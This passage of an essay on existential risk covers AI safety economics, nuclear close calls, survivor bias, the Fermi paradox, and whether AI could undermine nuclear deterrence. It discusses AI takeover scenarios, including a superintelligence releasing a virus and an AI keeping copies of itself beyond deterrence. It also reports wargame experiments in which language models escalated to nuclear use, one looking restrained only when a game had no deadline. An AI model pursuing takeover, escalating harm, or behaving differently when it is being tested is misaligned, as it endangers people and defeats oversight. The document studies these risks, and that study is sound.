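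Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask how much a planner acting for all humanity would pay to reduce the risk that AI takes over and causes extinction. The planner would pay a great deal, even if the risk were already low, given what they consider a realistic aversion to risk. If no amount of spending could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer never to build AI that can do all human work. This result reverses only if the value of consumption has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

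Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Binder's model supports this conclusion even for people who think nuclear war is a strong reason to hurry. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and an initial AI risk of 10%, doubling the rate of safety progress from 10% to 20% a year would shorten the best wait from 23 years to 15 and raise the chance of success from 96.7% to 98%.

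## What nuclear history and the absence of visible aliens can show

Binder's model needs a figure for the yearly danger people face while they wait for safer AI. One way to estimate it is to look at how often disasters have happened. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki, and astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation in a record that covers billions of years. Both records share a weakness. Only survivors can look back on their own past, so a species that had taken enormous risks and been lucky would find much the same history as one that had never been in danger.

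### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 and forced it to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, by the officer Vadim Orlov, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

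The National Security Archive, an American research group that collects declassified documents, calls Orlov's description of the order controversial. Two other Soviet officers remembered events differently, though Peace News argues that the accounts may not conflict. All three accounts agree that Savitsky had the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. He needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire it.

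Arkhipov described a different danger at a Moscow conference in 1997, in a talk the National Security Archive later published. After the submarine surfaced, an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. Arkhipov said that Savitsky might have dived by instinct, and that once underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane was firing at them or only near them. But he played down his own role and how close the captain came to using the torpedo.

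In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

Nielsen's claim that Arkhipov and Petrov each stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange is stronger than the evidence supports. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and the leaders above him could have waited for ground radar, which showed no missiles. If Arkhipov's submarine had fired its nuclear torpedo at an American ship, a general war might have started, or the two governments might have stopped after one explosion. The incidents do show that a nuclear weapon could have gone off without any leader deciding to start a war.

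President Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, that year carried as much risk as 81 years at a steady 0.5% to 0.9% a year. But he was guessing, and he did not know about the torpedo.

### What 81 quiet years can show

The simplest way to turn the record into a probability is a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

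(s + 1)/(n + 2).

After 81 years without wartime use of nuclear weapons, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of such use at 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. Assuming a constant yearly chance p, solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.6%. At that rate, 81 years without wartime use would have a one-in-twenty chance.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it |
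|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against a constant risk of 10% a year but weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%, since 81 years without a catastrophe are only about twice as likely at the lower rate. In Binder's example, a tenfold difference in the existential hazard changed the best wait from one year to 23.

Laplace's estimate also depends on its starting assumption, which is that every yearly risk from zero to certainty is equally likely. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, halves the estimate to 0.6%. Counting 1945 as a year of nuclear use in war doubles Laplace's estimate from 1.2% to 2.4%, though the United States then faced no enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

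Nielsen asks whether the world will go another 81 years, or another thousand, without using nuclear weapons in war. Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance for the first and 8% for the second. Both chances are higher than a constant 1.2% annual risk would give, because under Laplace's rule the estimated risk falls with each further year without nuclear use.

The 3.6% bound covers full-scale nuclear war, because anyone fighting one would have to use a nuclear weapon. But the record contains no case in which one nuclear-armed state used such a weapon against another, so it cannot be used to estimate how often one use would lead to full-scale war, or how often such a war would end humanity's prospects. Suppose that one use in ten led to full-scale war and one such war in 100 ended humanity's prospects. Laplace's 1.2% would then imply an existential risk of about 0.0012% a year. If the fractions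 were one in two and one in ten, the risk would be 0.06%, which is 50 times higher.

Treating each year as a separate trial may also overstate how much evidence the record provides. If most of the danger comes in crises, the number of crises matters more than the number of years. If there have been ten serious crises, for example, Laplace's rule gives an 8% chance that the next one leads to nuclear use, with an upper bound of 26%.

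### The anthropic shadow

Survivors may underestimate these risks even if they do the statistics correctly, because disasters that would have prevented anyone from being here to count them are missing from the record. The astronomer Milan Ćirković described this problem in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which mainly concerns asteroids and volcanoes. He and two colleagues later named it the "anthropic shadow".

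Let P be the chance that a disaster happens over some period, and Q the chance that observers survive it. Among the worlds that still have observers at the end, the fraction with a disaster in their past is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If 1,000 worlds each had a 50% chance of a terrible war and a 10% chance of surviving one, about 500 would avoid the war and 50 would live through it. Historians would exist on those 550 worlds, and only about 9% of the worlds would have a war in their records, although the true chance was 50%. Ćirković called the true chance divided by the recorded rate the "anthropic overconfidence parameter". It is 5.5 in this example, and it grows without limit as the chance of surviving a war approaches zero.

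The shadow is therefore strongest for events that kill everyone, and nuclear war is probably not one of them. In the most severe case modelled by Xia's team, more than two billion people would still have enough food, and some of them would remember the war. If historians survive 99 such wars out of 100, the parameter is almost 1. Counting individual people instead of worlds gives a larger correction. If five billion out of eight billion die, a true chance of 50% looks like 27%, so the record understates the risk by a factor of about two. For an engineered organism that killed everyone, the absence of any past case would be far less reassuring.

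A more basic objection is that a long record of survival is surprising if the risk is high, even for survivors. Suppose that since 1945 there had been a 10% chance each year of a war that killed everyone. Most people who ever lived with the bomb would have lived in its first decade or two, and hardly anyone would have reached 2026. People alive in 2026 therefore have some reason to think the risk was lower. Defenders of the anthropic shadow argument reply that anyone who asks the question in 2026 must have survived until then, whatever the risk was. Philosophers still disagree about which of these facts to start from.

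Evidence that does not depend on human survival avoids the dispute. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used evidence of this kind, the age of the Earth, to estimate a limit on how often cosmic accidents destroy whole planets. If such accidents were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before an accident could reach them, but the Earth formed rather late. This method works only for dangers unrelated to human activity. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the record of close calls, which leave witnesses, so it matters whether historians are right about how close each one came to nuclear war.

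### The natural background

Humanity has a much longer record of surviving natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of that record to estimate how high the natural extinction rate could be. Assuming a constant hazard rate, they calculated the rates at which humanity's chance of surviving this long would be one in ten and one in a million.

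| Record begins with | Years survived | Yearly extinction risk at which survival is 1 in 10 | Yearly risk at which it is 1 in a million | What the bound assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | The risk has stayed constant or fallen |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | Also, that the fossil is a modern human, although its skull may have older features |
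| The split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 42,000 | Also, that ancestors since the split faced similar risks |
| The first members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | Also, that the risk to the whole genus is a guide to the risk to one species |

These are upper limits, so the real rate could be much lower. They cover dangers nobody has thought of, as long as those dangers are no worse now than they were for early humans.

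To test for an anthropic shadow, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species might take to become able to study its own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, survivor bias is small. The one-in-a-million bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2, even if the step usually takes billions of years. This is because a species that faces a high extinction rate and still produces scientists must have produced them early, so those scientists would find that their species had a short history.

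The bias becomes severe only if science cannot arrive early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to arrive, every scientist would find at least 200,000 years of past survival, however great the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this scenario implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. That shows the pace of cultural change could vary, but not that people could have learned to date fossils much earlier.

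The bounds also fit other evidence. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike about once in six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are a harder case, since one estimate puts them only 17,000 years apart. But humanity survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

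For comparison, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took Kennedy's odds and supposed that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. The extinction risk from nuclear war in 1962 alone would then have been more than four times their loosest limit on the natural rate, and more than 250 times the strictest figure in the table. One in 1,000 is only an assumption, but the natural risk would be larger only if that figure were far too high. The fossil record therefore gives good reason to think that people are now a greater danger to themselves than nature is. It is no help in ranking nuclear weapons against later technologies, because early humans faced neither.

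### Warnings that have come due

Some predictions of disaster came with dates, so people can check them. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued, but none did. That failure counts heavily against Snow's prediction, but it is little evidence against lower estimates of the risk. If the risk had been 1% each year, the chance of a decade without such an explosion would still have been about 90%.

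The best-documented wager of this kind concerns biology. In 2002 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted that bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident) would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake. They explained their general reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021). Rees thought a rare, extreme event could cancel out many years of steady progress. Pinker thought people treat pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which distorts the odds. He also argued, as Amodei did later, that few people have both the motive and the skill for such an attack.

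COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of 11 listed public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley went through the list that December and expected none to take a position.

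The rule therefore favoured Pinker for reasons that had little to do with biology. He told Ridley he would probably win, but put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) admitted that the original terms had been too vague to settle the bet and that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

The origin of COVID remains unresolved. An expert panel appointed by the World Health Organization reported in 2025 that it had not received much of the information it needed, and WHO (2025) kept every hypothesis open. In *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature* (2026), 23 of the panel's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that nobody can yet be certain.

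If the virus did escape from a laboratory, an accident in biological research has already killed many times more people than the atomic bombs of 1945. Even a death toll that large is far from endangering civilisation, and the bet's threshold was lower still, at a million casualties.

### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

Other civilisations would provide a much larger sample, if anyone could find them. At Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" The question is hard because the galaxy is so old. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, cites estimates that a technological civilisation could spread across the galaxy in one million to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so an early civilisation would have had time to do this many times over.

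In the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson concluded that there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads visibly among the stars. He called this barrier the Great Filter. It may lie in humanity's past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or it may lie ahead, in which case humanity would probably not get past it. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped explorers would find no life on Mars, because life that had started twice in one solar system would probably be common, making a filter in the past less likely.

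Bostrom also wrote that a technology could act as the filter only if virtually every sufficiently advanced civilisation discovered it and the discovery almost always ended in existential disaster. Sotos, whose model of biological weapons appears in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, thought such weapons could meet this standard.

Nuclear weapons are a poor candidate for the filter, which would have to stop nearly every civilisation permanently. Physical estimates suggest that even a severe nuclear war would leave survivors, and in some cases their descendants might rebuild and eventually reach other planets. If the filter is ahead of us, it is therefore more likely to be something worse than today's nuclear arsenals. This is the astronomical argument that later technologies dwarf the nuclear threat, and it depends entirely on the filter being ahead of us.

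### Garrett's proposal about AI

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI is the filter. He argued that civilisations develop superintelligence within decades but need much longer to build self-sustaining settlements on other planets, so a disaster strikes while everyone is still on the home planet. He thought it might come before superintelligence, if rival groups gave AI control of weapons and set off a thermonuclear war, or afterwards, if a superintelligence released a lethal virus.

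He estimated that civilisations which can communicate by radio last only 100 to 200 years. To see what this implies, he used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, by multiplying the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime of a civilisation, L. Garrett took 0.1 a year for the astronomical factors together and an optimistic 0.1 for the chances that life, intelligence and technology develop. This gives

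N = 0.01 × L,

so only one or two such civilisations would exist at a time. Radio telescopes, which see a small part of the sky at once, would probably miss them.

The calculation shows that Garrett's idea is consistent with the silence, but so are many others. If the biological factors come to one in 100,000 instead of one in ten, civilisations could last a million years each and there would still be only about one in the galaxy. Garrett noted that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude below his. The lifetime of 100 to 200 years comes from his guesses about AI and space travel on Earth, not from astronomical observations.

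### Life may simply be rare

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that there is no paradox to explain. People usually put a single best guess into each part of the Drake equation, which hides how little they know. The paper illustrates this mistake with nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to their average of 0.1 gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100, and the chance that it has none is around 4 in 10^44. Drawing each factor at random instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time, because several low values can easily occur together.

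They then did the same with published guesses about the real factors, mixing values from different researchers. The average result was 53 million civilisations in the galaxy, but there was a 30% chance of fewer than one. They thought even this understated the uncertainty, since the rate at which life begins could differ by 200 orders of magnitude or more. The existence of life on Earth doesn't help much in estimating that rate, because every observer lives on a planet where life began. Survival is a poor guide to risk for the same reason.

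Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about humanity's survival. A rough calculation shows that their argument still leaves some room for a filter ahead. Suppose their 30% is the chance that life is too rare for anyone to be visible, and there is a separate 1% chance that nearly all civilisations destroy themselves. The probability of a silent sky is then about 31%, and seeing one raises the chance of near-universal self-destruction from 1% to about 3%. Rarity remains a far more likely explanation, and the more likely it is that life is rare, the smaller the increase becomes.

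Self-destruction would also have to be almost universal to explain the absence of visible aliens. If a million civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and 99% had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would have survived. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggested instead that exponential growth cannot last and that civilisations survive by staying small. In that case, the absence of visible aliens would not show whether civilisations die early.

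### Why a hostile AI might be visible

Another objection to AI as a filter is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist afterwards and might spread through the galaxy, whereas a plague or a nuclear war would leave a dead planet. Garrett acknowledged that machines would be especially well suited to space travel. To explain the silence, AI would have to destroy itself too, stay at home, or expand in ways that people cannot see.

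A recent exchange concerns the last two possibilities. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) responds to Popov's proposal that AI would be too rational to expand, because space conquest serves a human desire for prestige. The paper argues that what is rational depends on an AI's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge, observe rare forms of life or protect itself from disaster would have good reasons to send out at least a few quiet probes. Once a civilisation has advanced AI and industry that runs itself, the absence of such probes becomes hard to explain.

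That objection is strongest against an AI that seeks unlimited resources, the kind many people fear most, since it would have little reason to hide. It is weaker against small probes, which could be in the solar system unnoticed. If the sky contains evidence of a filter ahead, that evidence points more towards dangers that leave nobody behind, such as engineered diseases, than towards a superintelligence that outlives its makers. But a galaxy in which nobody ever built an AI would look just as empty, so we cannot conclude from the emptiness that building one is safe.

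## Whether advanced AI would overturn nuclear deterrence

Neither the nuclear record nor the search for aliens shows what happens when a new technology directly affects nuclear weapons. Amodei feared that AI might locate missile submarines, which could allow what Bostrom called a "safe first strike". AI that could disarm a nuclear power would remove part of the nuclear threat, but it might first make nuclear war much more likely. Analysts disagree about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, mainly because they differ on how certain an attacker would have to be and how quickly a defender could respond.

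### Why a secure second strike deters

Starting a war with a state that has a secure second strike is suicidal, even for a rival with more warheads. The United States protects its weapons by dividing them between silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also have missiles on trucks that can move between hiding places.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, studied how AI might weaken this protection. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay they first published in *Foreign Affairs*, describe three ways a state could lose its second strike:

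- **Destruction of its forces:** a rival finds and destroys all its nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike".
- **Disruption of command:** a rival disables the networks that detect an attack and carry the order to retaliate.
- **Missile defence:** a rival shoots down whatever the state launches in reply.

The first of these is demanding. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance for each launcher, that rises to about 90%, which still leaves about a one-in-ten chance that the state can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Real outcomes would not be independent, since a decoy that fooled the attacker once would probably fool it many times.

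Strategists disagree about whether an attack on a rival's nuclear forces must succeed completely to undermine deterrence. Winter-Levy said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released in March 2026 that most academics think it must, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. On their view, AI that made an attack 99% effective instead of 90% would matter a great deal, even if a perfect strike remained impossible.

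The threat of a second strike also protects only the interests for which a state might plausibly risk nuclear war. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.) A country with a large lead in AI might therefore win many more proxy wars while every nuclear arsenal remained intact. But it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so Goldstein and Salib conclude that winning the AI race would not by itself let a country rule the world.

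### The case that deterrence will survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help attackers without giving them the near-certainty of success they would need. Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines make so little noise compared with the ocean around them that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but an attacker would have to follow every submarine across tens of millions of square miles. Missing one could be disastrous, since a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

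Missile trucks are a more promising target for AI, because finding them partly involves recognising patterns in more satellite images than analysts can examine. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search. But the defender's possible responses are often cheap, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster. Even a country that had fallen behind in AI could take these measures.

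An attacker could also target the command system, but some Russian, Chinese and American command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where they might survive a direct hit even if AI located them more precisely. Winter-Levy thought AI could most plausibly help through cyberattacks, though these might only delay retaliation. Even a successful attack on a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

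Missile defence has a poor record against large attacks, partly because decoys cost much less than the interceptors fired at them. Winter-Levy cited a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He and Lalwani thought even a perfect shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into the country.

Their best argument is that nobody could test the whole attack in advance. A navy can practise following one submarine, but it cannot rehearse destroying every weapon a rival owns, and testing malicious software inside a rival's command network might look like the start of a war. An AI system might report that it had found every Chinese weapon, but a president would still have to decide whether to risk the country's survival on that report. Doubt about the report would restrain the attacker even if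 the AI were right.

There is some historical evidence for both sides. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, which suggests that leaders may not exploit even an overwhelming advantage. But defenders do not always respond in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly suppose, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter.

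### The case that a large lead could break it

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026), an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the expense of missile defence has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. He bases this on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

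Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which devote 28% to 48% of their spending to research and development, 21% to 22% to administration and sales, and 31% to 51% to production and launches. Most of the spending in the first two categories pays for mental work that AI might do. He thinks components would become cheaper too, because a satellite instrument that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

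These figures support a large saving, but they do not establish a tenfold one. Even if research, administration and sales cost nothing, the companies would still spend 31% to 51% of what they spend now, a two- to threefold reduction. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by 68% to 80%, but Pimpale does not assume any progress in robotics. His interceptor example requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold one would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, although a much richer country might accept that price.

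In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At $100,000 each, they would cost $10 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. But at any moment, most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, reports that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one modern North Korean missile. If that requirement grew in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 of them launched together from one place.

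Such a defence would fail against Russia's full arsenal but might be enough against the missiles left after an attack on their launchers. Pimpale's case is strongest here because he combines missile defence with such an attack. In the earlier example, each launcher had a 1% chance of surviving. If each carried one missile and the defence stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 37% to about 90%. Pimpale also expects cheaper satellites and underwater drones to make submarines and missile trucks easier to follow, though Winter-Levy doubts that enough drones could stay at sea for long enough.

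Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build all this. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt it, and he put the American lead at about seven months. His forecast of AI progress already looks too slow for software. He expected AI to complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but in 2026 it often finishes work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Factories, test flights and launches may not speed up as much, which would give a rival time to respond.

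The likely result may therefore differ by country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a large arsenal but little AI industry, and the post predicts that it will gradually lose influence as its economy becomes obsolete. Small nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable, since they have fewer weapons to find or intercept. On this view, a nuclear arsenal mostly gives a country time, which is useful only if the country can use it to build better defences.

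One reader of the post raised a problem that most of this analysis omits. Deterrence works on leaders who would lose their cities and people. An AI acting for itself could keep copies in many places and might accept the destruction of 99% of its side if the remaining 1% could rebuild without opposition, so threats that have restrained governments for decades might have little effect on it.

### The danger of expecting to lose a deterrent

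The period of change could be more dangerous than either a world of secure arsenals or one in which a single country had already disarmed the rest. As MacAskill and Moorhouse warned in the case of missile defence, a government that expects to lose its deterrent may feel pressure to attack first. Suppose it scores the country's losses out of 100, giving 50 to a war now and 80 to being left defenceless against a rival. If it thinks its rival has a 70% chance of gaining the power to disarm it, waiting has an expected loss of 56, so war looks slightly better. At 50%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 40. These figures are invented, but they show that the government's belief is enough to create the danger, even if the rival's technology never works.

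Most frightened governments would probably try other measures first, and some would make an accidental war more likely. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons, leave less time for decisions and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a state might let junior officers launch missiles, in case a rival cut their communications with the capital. Goldstein and Salib describe "dead hand" systems that would fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a signal to prevent it. Such measures would make it easier to start the fast, automated wars that Vinge feared.

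Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. If so, a country that makes its rival's arsenal look vulnerable also makes itself less safe. A frightened government might also accept more risk from AI itself and launch a superintelligence sooner, as in Binder's model.

The danger depends on whether AI improves faster than governments can adapt. Winter-Levy pointed out that nobody could fill the oceans with sensors or build a huge missile defence in secret. But a country could use AI to extract more from intelligence it already collected without its rivals noticing. They might not know that they had become vulnerable, or might wrongly suspect that they had. He thought bureaucracy, testing and leaders' caution would slow an attacker even if the technology improved overnight,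 but he could not say by how much.

A treaty could limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power that armed forces use. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, because only its rival would gain. That is too pessimistic if the leader takes the danger of a pre-emptive war seriously, since the leader would also be a target.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a different way to manage this fear. It argues that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals completely, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. States would therefore have good reason to sabotage any rival's attempt to build one first. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), and argues that the leading AI powers are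 already in it because data centres are easy to damage.

In their account, a state would begin with espionage and then covertly disrupt a rival's training run. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, the data centre itself. They want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also propose putting data centres far from cities and using inspections to reassure rivals that a project is not a bid for dominance.

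The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but outsiders cannot easily tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. Sabotage also has to come early because, as Pimpale notes, the capable AI already exists once the lead is large enough. He also warns that direct attacks on data centres would probably start wars.

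MAIM also requires more action than MAD. A government can leave its missiles alone for decades under MAD as long as nobody attacks, but under MAIM it has to keep judging its rival's progress and stopping the rival whenever it gets too far. Each delay may last only until the rival repairs the damage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* still finds much of value for AI policy in Cold War ideas about escalation and mutual vulnerability, provided strategists apply them with care.

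The case for MAIM also depends on whether states could still launch a nuclear second strike once AI is advanced. If nuclear deterrence survives, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, a state that loses the AI race can still defend its vital interests and has less reason to bomb anyone's data centres. The leader could also threaten nuclear retaliation against such an attack. If AI breaks nuclear deterrence, a lagging state has a much stronger and more dangerous reason to attack. The best defence of MAIM is that states will feel this pressure whether or not anyone endorses the idea, so clear limits are better than improvised ones. This argument supports communication and inspections more strongly than it supports threats.

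### Language models as nuclear leaders

Researchers have also tested how AI systems behave when they make the decisions themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models that are now several generations old. Each model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, in ten runs of each of three scenarios. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

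Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment at King's College London. Three newer models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times.

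| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of all-out nuclear attack | Games in which it launched one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against other models. With one, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look far more restrained than it was.

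In these games, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

The rules explain some of this. On each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had acted more aggressively, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Deaths did not affect the final score. Using tactical weapons therefore often improved a model's chances of winning, and making concessions reduced them. Payne's experiment is better evidence of how models pursue a goal under pressure than of how they would advise a government that cared about its population.

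A much larger test produced very different figures. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about 151 situations involving real countries and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They chose either to threaten or to use them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

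The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Payne counted whole games and Jensen's team counted single answers. The two players in Payne's games made an average of about 31 decisions per game between them. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and how each side responded to the other.

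The models in Jensen's test were also inconsistent. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, which makes it a poor guide in a crisis. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

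*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The experiment therefore did not test deterrence, but it resembles the choice facing a state that could carry out a perfect disarming strike. GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run, even when it was certain to win without launching. When similarly certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. The instructions encouraged launching, because they presented the decision as a board game, told the models to win and never mentioned civilians.

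None of these experiments compared the models with people facing the same choices under the same rules, so they cannot show that AI would be more aggressive than human leaders. They also do not measure the chance of a real war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A more immediate concern is that AI could shape the intelligence and options those people receive.

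### Accepting nuclear risk to stop AI

If superintelligence is far more dangerous than nuclear war, preventing it might justify risking nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He thought the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wrote that countries backing the ban should be prepared to destroy a data centre that violated it by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange".

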